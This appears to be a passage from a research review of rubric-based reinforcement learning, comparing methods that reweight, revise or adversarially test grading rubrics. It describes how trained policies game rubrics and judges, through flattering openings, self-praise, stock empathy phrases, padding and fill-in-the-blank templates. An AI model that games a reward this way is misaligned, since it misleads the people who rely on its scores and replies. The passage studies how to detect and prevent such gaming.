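He et al. report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, and that without them the policy tended to produce artefacts or overlong replies. They give examples of this but no counts. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they found the improved judge harder to exploit. The policy's score on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the added criteria contributed.

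The paper does isolate the effect of the all-or-nothing rule, which rewards a reply only if it meets every criterion. The rule scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the fraction of criteria met. The benchmark favours the rule because it also counts only replies that meet every criterion. Even so, the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns, by 64.4 to 56.4. The paper reports an average of 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores it lists average 52.8, so the mixture may have done worse than either reward alone.

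Experiments by Ryu and colleagues suggest that penalties have much less effect inside a weighted sum. When they added two general criteria, that every part of the reply be necessary and that every claim be correct, replies became only 8% shorter. After training with these additions, the policy met 34.0% of absence-based criteria, compared with 37.2% after training without them and 40.4% before training. Two criteria have little influence in a long list, especially when presence-based criteria already carry most of the weight. But padding is a vaguer fault than self-praise, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the all-or-nothing rule caused the difference.

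The criteria in AdvancedIF target the wording of one known trick and one feature of layout, by forbidding replies that break off. A developer could also target tactics, with a criterion such as "does not begin by validating the user's feelings". The policy might then relocate the formula, for example by beginning every reply with a paraphrase of the user's message.

### Favouring criteria that divide the replies

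Weights can also change during training. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a criterion's importance from how much the policy can currently learn from it. Its method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that some replies in the current group meet and others miss. It uses these adjusted weights only in training and keeps the human-assigned weights for evaluation.

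*RuACT* describes a simplified version that uses only the current group. It multiplies each criterion's weight by

$$a = 1 + 4\eta\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of replies that meet the criterion and $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplier is 1.5 when half the replies meet the criterion and 1 when all or none do.

Suppose eight of 16 replies to the funeral message contain a stock condolence, and only one addresses the guilt. The condolence criterion's weight rises from 1 to 1.5, while the guilt criterion's rises only from 3 to 3.35. Guilt now counts 2.2 times as much as condolences, down from three times. The formula doesn't distinguish a spreading stock phrase from a spreading improvement, because in both cases some replies meet the criterion and others don't.

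In their own tests, Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with ordinary GRPO using three starting models and two datasets, one with images. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. It raised both the average rubric reward and the share of prompts on which a reply met every required criterion. GRPO needed 2.5 to 4 times as many training steps to reach the same plateau.

*Rubric Dropout* later reported the opposite result on HealthBench-Hard. Over steps 400 to 600, POW3R's average reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for training with no intervention. With POW3R, the training judge gave credit that the reference judge rejected on 42.2% of criteria, compared with 40.4% without it. Tyagi and Yunzhong He worked on both papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference.

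Tyagi and colleagues tested whether the policy met more of the rubric and learned to do so faster, while *Rubric Dropout* tested the policy late in training, with a stronger judge and on prompts unlike those in training. It didn't test POW3R's claims about performance on familiar data. The best checkpoints scored almost the same, 31.0% with POW3R and 31.2% without, so the gap opened only after the peak. A method that speeds up learning of the rubric could also speed up exploitation of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* similarly suggests that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game, but it didn't test this explanation.

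The gap of 1.2 points may also be noise. POW3R did worse at every checkpoint the researchers compared, but these came from a single run of each method. POW3R may therefore train models faster but need an earlier stopping point. Neither study compared wording, layout or tactics across prompts. POW3R doesn't target any of these, and it can speed up the learning of a good or bad habit in any of them as long as the replies in a group still differ.

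*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. The method treats criteria as exam questions of different difficulty and estimates the quality that best explains which ones a reply passed. Two replies with the same total can then earn different rewards. In a four-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria, with one run per method. The estimate assumes that better replies are more likely to meet each criterion. A criterion that a stock phrase can satisfy may break that assumption, because a poor reply can include the phrase as easily as a good one.

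## What happens when criteria are revised as the model learns to exploit them?

Weights and penalties can act only on criteria that someone has already written. If the policy finds a trick that the rubric doesn't cover, the developer has to change the criteria themselves, and several research groups now do so during training. Their methods follow the same loop:

1. The current policy writes replies to training prompts.
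2. A reviewer, who may be a person or a language model, looks for a fault that the rubric fails to penalize or a merit that it fails to reward.
3. The reviewer adds a criterion or rewrites an existing one.
4. Training continues with the revised rubric, and the process repeats.

Suppose the policy answers the message about the missed funeral with "It's natural to feel guilty about this," and a lenient judge decides that this sentence addresses the guilt. A reviewer could change the criterion to "explains why the user isn't to blame for having been absent". The sentence would no longer earn reward on this prompt, but it would still earn reward on every other prompt with a loose criterion about guilt. The revision makes the policy less formulaic only if the reviewer also revises the rubrics for those prompts or the policy generalizes from a single correction.

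### Flattering openings and self-praise

An early version of the loop ran only once, between training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained an open 30-billion-parameter model to write and converse more like a human. In the first runs, which covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined replies with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a new rubric against two of them: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the reply itself with remarks such as "This is a high-quality response".

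The new rubric is a filter that sets a reply's reward to zero, whatever its other merits, if the first sentence compliments the question or any part of the text praises the reply itself. Huang and colleagues used the filter in all later stages. They report that training became more stable and could continue for longer, because the filter reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had spoiled earlier runs. They don't report how many replies contained either kind of praise before or after the filter was added, and they didn't train a comparison model without it.

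The filter would also miss a compliment in the second sentence, or one that praises the user instead of the question, such as "It took courage to write this." A policy that had learned to flatter could easily switch to either, although there is no evidence that this one did.

Huang and colleagues also instructed the judge to treat any reply that wasn't adapted to the user's context as deficient, but such a judge still can't detect repetition across prompts. Asked when it had felt most alive, the untrained model began with the familiar disclaimer that it has no emotions. A version trained towards a plain narrative style dropped the disclaimer and invented a solo trek through the Alps, but it twice used a "not X but Y" contrast, as in "not a place of danger, but of dialogue". In a story about packing a suitcase, the main trained model used this pattern at least four times and the untrained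 model once. In a story about a lighthouse keeper, the two models hardly differed.

Huang and colleagues published these samples as illustrations and don't discuss the pattern. A few samples can't establish that training made it more common, especially since the trained model's suitcase story is longer. But they show a recurring pattern that a filter for praise would miss.

### New criteria from pairs of replies

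Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automated the revision of criteria and ran it at every training step. For each prompt, their method, OnlineRubrics, pairs eight replies from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares each pair and writes weighted criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. The researchers instruct it to watch for reward hacking and to base every criterion on something in one of the two replies. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the prompt's human-written rubric.

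In one of the paper's examples, about a test for carbon dioxide, the human rubric gives full marks for saying that limewater turns milky. It doesn't penalize a reply for adding an irrelevant fact about the solubility of calcium carbonate, or reward one for adding the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing two such replies can reveal both gaps in the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,500 everyday prompts. The table gives the average score on human-written rubrics for other prompts, followed by win rates on two benchmarks.

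| Training rubric | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written plus criteria from single replies | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
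| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The paper's reported gain of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Correcting for length shrinks the gain to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. On this corrected measure, the fixed general criteria, taken from the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues, do about as well as OnlineRubrics with the previous step as control. OnlineRubrics leads them by 2 to 3 points on Arena-Hard, which is better evidence for revising criteria. On a separate set of expert science and mathematics prompts, OnlineRubrics raised GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 36.2% to at most 38.1%.

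Rezaei and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to comparing pairs, since criteria drawn from single replies helped less. But those single replies came from the initial model, so o3-mini received no replies from the policy as it trained. The difference could come from comparing pairs or from using the current policy's replies.

They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the average update that the true standard of quality would produce, and $g_R$ the update that the rubric produces. If $w_I$ contains the weights of all the criteria missing from the rubric, then

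$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The first factor on the right depends on the policy, and the second is the total weight of what the rubric leaves out. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on how far training can go wrong. This holds if the new criterion is part of the true standard. If o3-mini adds a criterion that isn't part of it, it introduces an error that the formula doesn't include.

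Some of the new criteria could introduce such errors. The researchers had a model group the changes to the rubrics, and 7.7% were about substance and resistance to gaming, such as avoiding "over-enumeration", but another 6.6% were about organization. One new criterion for a question about how a protein protects neurons is the use of sections, subheadings or bullet points. Clear organization may well improve that answer. But if o3-mini writes similar criteria for many prompts, layout becomes a general criterion again, even though each rubric was revised separately.

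### Rewriting an exploited criterion

OnlineRubrics adds criteria but leaves the flawed ones in place. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution*, object that such lists keep growing and their criteria can conflict. They also argue that a judge comparing two arbitrary replies may pick up on incidental differences, and may miss a new way to exploit the criteria because neither reply shows what it looks like to meet them honestly.

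Their method therefore gives the judge an anchor, a strong reply that GPT-4.1 wrote with the prompt and rubric in view. Two other models checked whether each anchor satisfied its rubric in substance, and the researchers kept about 9,000 prompts whose anchors both models accepted. (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, which fits criteria to the turns of a conversation, is a different method with a similar name.)

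At each training step, the judge compares the anchor with the policy's highest-scoring reply to the same prompt. It looks only at the criteria that this reply met, since an unmet criterion hasn't been exploited. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, which the paper calls a resist criterion. A reply that violates any prohibition loses its whole reward:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{k \in \text{resist}} s_k$$

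Here $R$ is the share of criteria met, and $s_k$ is 1 if the reply respects prohibition $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge finds no exploit, it writes a sharper criterion based on the most important difference in quality between the two replies.

In the funeral example, the policy's best reply might include "It's natural to feel guilty about this," while the anchor explains that the consulate's decision left the user no way to attend. The judge could rewrite the criterion to require that explanation, or to prohibit replies that name the guilt without discussing its cause. Under the prohibition, such a reply would score 0 even if it met every other criterion.

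Li, Song and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and report that their method scored best among those they compared on Arena-Hard, InFoBench and FollowBench. They also measured how often judges preferred the trained model's replies to GPT-4.1's on 300 separate prompts. Of the methods compared, which included OnlineRubrics, only theirs kept improving its win rate over 300 training steps. This test suits their method unusually well, because training had repeatedly rewarded the model for closing gaps with GPT-4.1.

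Li, Song and colleagues stress that the judge can also write a criterion for something the policy did better than the anchor, so the anchor isn't a ceiling. But comparing a reply with an anchor, like Zhang and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, is likely to miss a template that both replies follow. And because one model wrote every anchor, its habits help define what counts as honest compliance on all 9,000 prompts.

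### Clearer wording for the same requirement

MetaRubric, which Fan and Yoon developed to stop judges from giving credit for content that isn't there, revises criteria more cautiously. It is allowed to clarify what a criterion requires, but not to add or remove requirements. For example, a judge might decide that a remark about guidelines differing between regions meets the criterion "considers the patient's location". MetaRubric could reword the criterion as "asks for the patient's location", which the remark clearly doesn't do.

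Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the rubric. While the policy trains, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. A generic sentence that the judge would otherwise accept should get a low score for content. The reward also falls if a reply is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. On most tasks, a small model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the reply, and its results form part of the reward.

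At the end of each stage, MetaRubric adjusts weights by groups of criteria, because errors on any single criterion are too rare to be reliable. Each group $g$ has an adjustment $\tau_g$, which starts at zero and changes according to

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

where $L_g$ is the policy's failure rate on the group, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ is 0.1 in the published configuration. The method multiplies the original weight by $e^{\tau_g}$. If the policy fails a group 60% of the time and the average is 40%, the group's weight rises by about 2%. However many stages follow, a weight can't rise by more than a fifth.

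A language model then proposes a clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion, based on a reply that the current policy wrote. MetaRubric accepts the proposal only if it brings verdicts on 20 held-out cases closer to reference verdicts and a separate check finds the requirement unchanged. In the published configuration, GPT-5.4-mini judges replies during training, proposes and checks the revisions, and supplies the reference verdicts. Fan and Yoon had found that this model often credits content that isn't there, so a revision could pass every check and still leave that error in place. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final tests.

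During training, MetaRubric revised 45% of the criteria for HealthBench conversations and lengthened the average criterion from 40.8 to 46.3 words. For PubMedQA, a set of research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, every rubric began as the same six-item template with the correct answer filled in. MetaRubric revised 30% of those criteria, which made parts of the general rubric specific to the prompt. For a study of how the prostate bed moves, for example, it named the finding a reply had to report and the unsupported claims the reply had to avoid.

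On PubMedQA, MetaRubric scored 6 to 20 points higher than GRPO with an unrevised rubric, depending on the model. Its lead over the best of three other training algorithms was 0.2 to 1.8 points.

### Does the order of revisions matter?

If the benefit came from a better list of criteria, a developer could get it by training a new model on the finished list. Fan and Yoon tried this with two small models, one for text and one for images. The next table gives accuracy on HealthBench-Hard and the overall score on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. The fourth row is calculated by subtracting the drops they reported when they froze the rubric.

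| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| GRPO, unrevised rubric | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| MetaRubric with its rubric frozen at the start | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| New model trained on MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.0 | 26.4 |

The final rubric alone recovered 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain over the untrained model on the medical conversations and 20.7% on the X-rays. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions contributes to the method's gains, since each revision addresses the errors the policy is making at the time.

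GRPO gives this explanation some support, because a criterion that separates a trained policy's replies may be useless at the start of training, when every reply fails it. A looser version would let the policy learn the easy part first. If that is right, developers would have to keep revising a rubric for each new policy instead of writing one perfect rubric and reusing it for every model.

But the final rubric differs only modestly from the first. Its requirements are the same, its weights have moved by at most a fifth, and its criteria are a few words longer. It would be surprising if the timing of such small changes accounted for most of a 4-point gain. The new model even scored lower than one trained with ordinary GRPO on the unrevised rubric. If the retraining left out MetaRubric's evidence checks and quiz, their absence may explain some of the missing gain. If it kept them, the fairest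 comparison is with the frozen version, and using the revised wording from the start brought no improvement over that. Chance could also explain the result, since Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once.

Dr. GRPO, which changes how the policy learns from the rewards but not the rubric, slightly outscored MetaRubric on HealthBench-Hard. Timely revision may help, but this result is a further reason for caution because a different training algorithm helped about as much on this benchmark.

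### When a rubric no longer separates replies

A rubric can also need revision before anyone has spotted an exploit. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* treats nearly equal rewards for very different replies to a prompt as a warning sign. It trains one model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics. When too many groups of replies receive uniformly high rewards, training switches from answering to rubric writing. It switches back when the rubrics stop getting better.

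A preliminary experiment shows why the timing of revisions might matter. The researchers first alternated between the two kinds of practice on a fixed schedule. Between steps 400 and 1,000, the share of criteria no longer than 40 characters, which tend to be bare labels, rose from 4% to 12%, and the share of groups in which every reply earned the same reward rose from 27% to 44%. Regular revision had therefore not kept the criteria concrete. The paper reports that revising the criteria when replies stopped earning different rewards made them more specific and verifiable, and left fewer groups in which all replies earned the same reward.

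The method teaches the model to write rubrics with stored pairs of replies that the old rubric barely separated. A new rubric earns

$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old rubric's score for its preferred reply minus its score for the other, and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the same difference under the new rubric. If the old gap was 0.02, a new gap of 0.05 is enough for the maximum reward of 1.

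This rewards a new rubric for separating the two replies in the same order as the old one. If the old rubric scored a padded reply slightly higher, a new rubric that scores it much higher gets full marks, and one that reverses the order does not. If the two replies were tied, an arbitrary rule decided which counted as better. The new criteria may therefore be more concrete without measuring quality any better, and a fill-in-the-blank template can still satisfy them.

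### Do new habits replace the old ones?

To test whether revising the criteria just shifts the model from one habit to another, a study would need to count the old habit after each revision and look for new ones. Huang and colleagues report neither step for the two kinds of praise they penalized. Rezaei and colleagues analysed how their criteria changed, but didn't count exploits or repeated phrases in the trained model's replies. Fan and Yoon found that replies kept getting credit for content they didn't contain throughout training with a fixed rubric, but they don't report whether MetaRubric reduced this.

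MetaRubric's quiz comes closest to testing whether a reply depends on its prompt. The small model's accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points higher when it answered from MetaRubric's replies than from the replies of policies trained with ordinary GRPO, so MetaRubric's replies conveyed more facts about the case. But MetaRubric's policy had trained on similar questions, and a fixed template filled in with the right facts would also do well on the quiz.

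When replies to a prompt earn nearly equal rewards, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution* calculates what share of their three-word sequences are distinct and compares the replies' meanings. If they are too similar on both measures, it leaves them out of the policy's training, which avoids reinforcing the repetition but doesn't penalize it. Because the check only compares replies to the same prompt, it also misses a policy that gives the same 16 distinct replies to every prompt.

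Some revision methods produce records that a researcher could use to date each fix and measure repetition before and after it. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model check for reward hacking before it updates a rubric and record its findings for later updates. A sample note in its instructions describes a hypothetical criterion for wit that the policy exploits with sarcasm. In Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution, each new prohibition records a trick that the judge noticed at a particular step. Comparing either method with a parallel run without revisions would show which habits would have changed anyway.

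The records would still miss habits that both replies in a comparison share. In OnlineRubrics, the policy's previous step probably has nearly all the same habits as the current policy. The initial model is a better control for detecting habits the policy picked up in training, because it may lack them. On the benchmarks, neither control was consistently better.

Revision also always comes late, because rubrics that change during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced (*RubricArmor*, 2026). By the time a reviewer notices a habit, training may have rewarded it on thousands of prompts. This is one reason to look for a rubric's weaknesses before training begins.

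## Does testing a rubric against an adversary make it harder to game?

Before training starts, there are no replies from the trained model to search for tricks, so a second model has to invent the tricks. It can look for a poor reply that would pass the rubric, or a criterion that a good reply would fail. The general rubric for the funeral message has both faults, since the stock Reply A gets full marks and Reply B loses marks for not offering support.

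### Attack and repair

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for poor answers that a rubric would pass. A language model first writes a short rubric from the prompt alone, with equally weighted criteria. Their method, RubricArmor, then runs up to seven rounds of attack and repair:

1. An attacker reads the prompt and the rubric, writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the task, and describes the defect.
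2. A verifier grades the answer. If the answer misses a criterion, the attacker can use the feedback to revise it.
3. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge decides whether the defect is really there and does substantial harm. The judge sees the prompt, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric.
4. If the judge confirms the defect, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it.
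5. The verifier grades the same answer again. RubricArmor keeps the change only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer agrees that the new rubric still allows other correct answers.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric gives this answer full marks because it checks only the name, while the repaired rubric also checks the location. Most repairs seem to sharpen criteria rather than add them, since the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

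Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time and the repaired ones 77.1%, with ties counted as half. The rate was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't try to make them bad, and no judge checked them. Asking a model to criticize a rubric therefore improves it little unless the model also has to write a bad answer that meets the rubric.

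### Training on the repaired rubrics

The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on about 2,000 WildChat prompts, using either the original or the repaired rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies during training, and GPT-4.1 judged those in the tests. The communication quality scores in the table come from HealthBench-Hard, which is unrelated to the training prompts.

| Measure | Model | Untrained | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
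|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| Communication quality | Qwen2.5-3B | 46.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
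| | Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.2 | 58.2 |

The repaired rubrics did better in every row. Communication quality rose, whereas medical rubric training lowered it in InfiMed-ORBIT. However, the two studies used very different prompts.

Some of the gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same lead author, gives a rough idea of the noise. It reports scores for the same three untrained models on the same general benchmarks, with the same judge, and some scores differ by more than a point between the two papers. The 0.7-point gain for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval could therefore easily be chance, while the 6-point gain for the smallest model probably isn't.

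*Rubric Armor* treats gains that survive the corrections for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. That is reasonable, but tracking the gap between training and reference scores, which the paper didn't do, would have been a more direct test. The paper also concludes that the rubrics had converged because accuracy levelled off after the first few rounds, but accuracy would also level off if the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attack.

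### Testing whether a criterion is needed

*Rubrics on Trial* looks for the opposite fault, a criterion that good answers don't need to meet. It starts with an empty rubric and applies two tests to every proposed criterion.

In the removal test, a model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails the new one. In the addition test, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion, then edits it to comply. A comparator judges each pair of answers without seeing the rubric's scores. The criterion is accepted only if the comparator prefers the compliant answer in both tests.

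The paper uses a multiple-choice question about which number is prime to show why the removal test alone is not enough. The proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a compliant answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which loses because it gives no reason, so the criterion passes the removal test. But another answer explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the addition test ends in a tie and the criterion is rejected.

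Comparing answers also works better than comparing rubrics for spotting the better rubric. The researchers inserted a plausible but harmful criterion into 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite picked out the better rubric 15% to 36% of the time when it read the rubrics, but 65% to 77% when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

On the nine sets of answer pairs, the finished rubrics reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 76.1% for rubrics made without the addition test. Models trained with the finished rubrics also did better on most measures. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.9 with rubrics written in one attempt, 35.7 with rubrics refined by Zhang and colleagues' method, and 38.5 with the finished rubrics. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-4B were 42.2, 43.7 and 44.0.

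### Why fewer criteria might help

The theory behind these tests also suggests why unnecessary criteria could make replies formulaic. Suppose training teaches the policy to meet every criterion in rubric $r$ but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the starting model $\pi_0$. *Rubrics on Trial* proves that the trained policy is then the starting model with all non-compliant replies removed:

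$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{Z_r} \quad \text{if } y \text{ meets every criterion in } r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $Z_r$ is the share of the starting model's replies that comply. Adding a criterion cannot increase this share. If a rubric had ten independent criteria and half of the replies met each one, one reply in 1,024 would meet them all.

Narrowing the range of replies to one prompt doesn't necessarily make replies to different prompts more alike. A criterion about a visa refusal narrows the replies to the funeral message but not to the nursing student's prompt. But criteria that don't come from the user's needs are often general ones about layout, disclaimers or tone, and these narrow the replies to every prompt in the same way.

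The paper also derives how much a new criterion improves average quality in this idealized case. If a share $p$ of the replies that meet the current rubric already meet the new criterion, and those replies are better than the rest by $\Delta$ on average, the gain is

$$(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Suppose 80% of the replies to grieving users that meet a rubric's other criteria also offer further support, and that these replies average 0.1 points higher in quality than the rest on a seven-point scale. Adding "offers further support" to the rubric raises average quality by only 0.02 points, but it raises the share of replies that make the offer from 80% to 100%.

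This is an argument for dropping weak criteria, but the experiments don't test how dropping them affects repetition. *Rubrics on Trial* also doesn't show that shorter rubrics are better, because its rubrics kept growing slowly after accuracy levelled off. Its most relevant result is that when the worse of two answers was longer or had Markdown formatting, rubrics built with both tests led to the wrong choice less often than rubrics built without the addition test.

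*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial testing with pruning. A model writes deliberately weak answers that the rubric may not penalize, and a reviewer who can't see the rubric looks for defects to turn into new criteria. A later check removes any criterion that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. "Acknowledges the user's feelings" should fail that check, because a stock sentence satisfies it.

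In the first round of this process, the average rubric grew from 20.6 to 31.0 criteria before pruning cut it to 26.7. The correlation between the rubrics' rankings of answers and those of expert rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.395 as criteria were added, and pruning raised it to 0.408. A model trained on the finished rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the best competing method's rubrics. The researchers didn't train a model on their own rubrics from before the attacks and pruning.

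A weak criterion can also be rewritten instead of removed. *PReMISE* (2026) collects poor answers that earned credit and uses them to add clauses about what doesn't deserve credit or when the criterion applies. The revised criteria must not depend on a particular prompt, so one revision can cover every prompt that shares the criterion. For example, "acknowledges the user's feelings" could gain the clause "give no credit for a sentence that would suit any message". However, a fill-in-the-blank sentence about guilt would satisfy that clause, because it suits only messages about guilt.

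### A critic that chooses the criterion

All these methods complete the rubric before using it. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, has no fixed rubric. A critic reads each answer and names the one thing most likely to be wrong with it, and an outside check decides whether the critic is right. The answer gets a reward of 0 if so and 1 if not. The critic trains alongside the policy and learns which of its criticisms the check confirms.

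The argument for using an adversary is that an answer meets every possible criterion only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so the adversary looks for that one. A policy trained on a fixed rubric can learn to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect everything else. If a biography contains 20 facts and the rubric checks five, the other 15 can be wrong without lowering the score. A critic that reads the finished biography can check any of the 20, and its choice changes as the policy improves.

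The researchers tested the method on short biographies and computer programs. For biographies, the critic points to a suspicious fact and a program checks it against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test case. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks.

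To test whether the critic has to keep changing, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen critic. In another run, they replaced the outside check with random verdicts.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

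Training against the frozen critic produced a slightly higher share of correct facts, but partly because the policy wrote fewer facts overall. The frozen critic also became easier to evade. The outside check soon cleared about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic flagged, compared with only about 60% by round 16 for the critic that kept learning. On code, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small, with 93.3% passing a standard benchmark under the learning critic and 92.1% under the frozen one.

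A model giving emotional support could avoid criticism even more easily by saying less. "Your feelings are completely valid. I'm here for you" contains no facts that a critic could check in Wikipedia. The critic could object that the reply ignores the user's guilt, but another language model would probably have to judge whether that was a fault. The method depends on how reliable that judgment is, since the run with random verdicts did worse than no training.

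### Faults that the judge doesn't recognize

An attack in RubricArmor succeeds only if the attacker writes a defective answer and the quality judge recognizes the defect. Suppose the attacker produces a particular defect with probability $a$ in each round, and the judge confirms it with probability $j$. If the rounds are independent, the probability of finding the defect within $T$ rounds is

$$1-(1-aj)^T$$

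With $a = 0.5$ and $j = 0.6$, the chance of finding the defect within seven rounds is 92%. If the judge confirms the defect only 2% of the time ($j = 0.02$), the chance falls to 7%. If the judge never confirms it, the chance is zero regardless of the number of rounds.

In RubricArmor, the same language model plays the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so any blind spot it has affects every stage except the verifier's grading. *Rubric Armor* acknowledges that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric. Using a different model as the judge might catch more errors, but not if both models learned similar preferences.

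The accuracy figures fit this explanation. RubricArmor improved accuracy by 9 to 13 points on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but by only 2 to 4 points on chat, safety and code. Rubrics on Trial improved it by 7 to 28 points on the first group and 1 to 5 points on the second. A language model can often detect an error in a calculation, but it can't determine whether a program works just by reading it, and which of two chat replies is better may be a matter of taste. The difference could also have other causes. For example, RubricArmor's original rubrics already scored 90% on safety, which left little room for improvement.

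A pleasant stock reply is especially hard to catch. Suppose the attacker submits the fill-in-the-blank reply about the guilt, the visa refusal and the candle, and argues that it is flawed because the same three sentences would work for anyone. The judge sees only one message and one reply that answers it well. Under its instructions, an attack counts only if the reply substantially harms the task, so the judge would probably reject this one.

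The judge's preferences can also add a formula to the rubric. In the addition test, for example, the strong answer could be Reply B, and the edited version could open with "I'm so sorry for your loss." A judge that favors warm openings would pick the edited version, and the condolence criterion could then be added to the rubric for every bereaved user. This could happen even if the judge is right about each reply, since people also like templated empathy.

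No experiment with RubricArmor, Rubrics on Trial, Rubricon or RLAC focused on emotional support or disputes about values. The WildChat prompts may include some such messages, but neither paper that used the prompts reports separate results for them. The safety tests come closest, because refusing a request involves a value judgement, but they don't show whether the refusals were formulaic. Rubricon's tests cover finance, law, consulting, physics, shopping and health.

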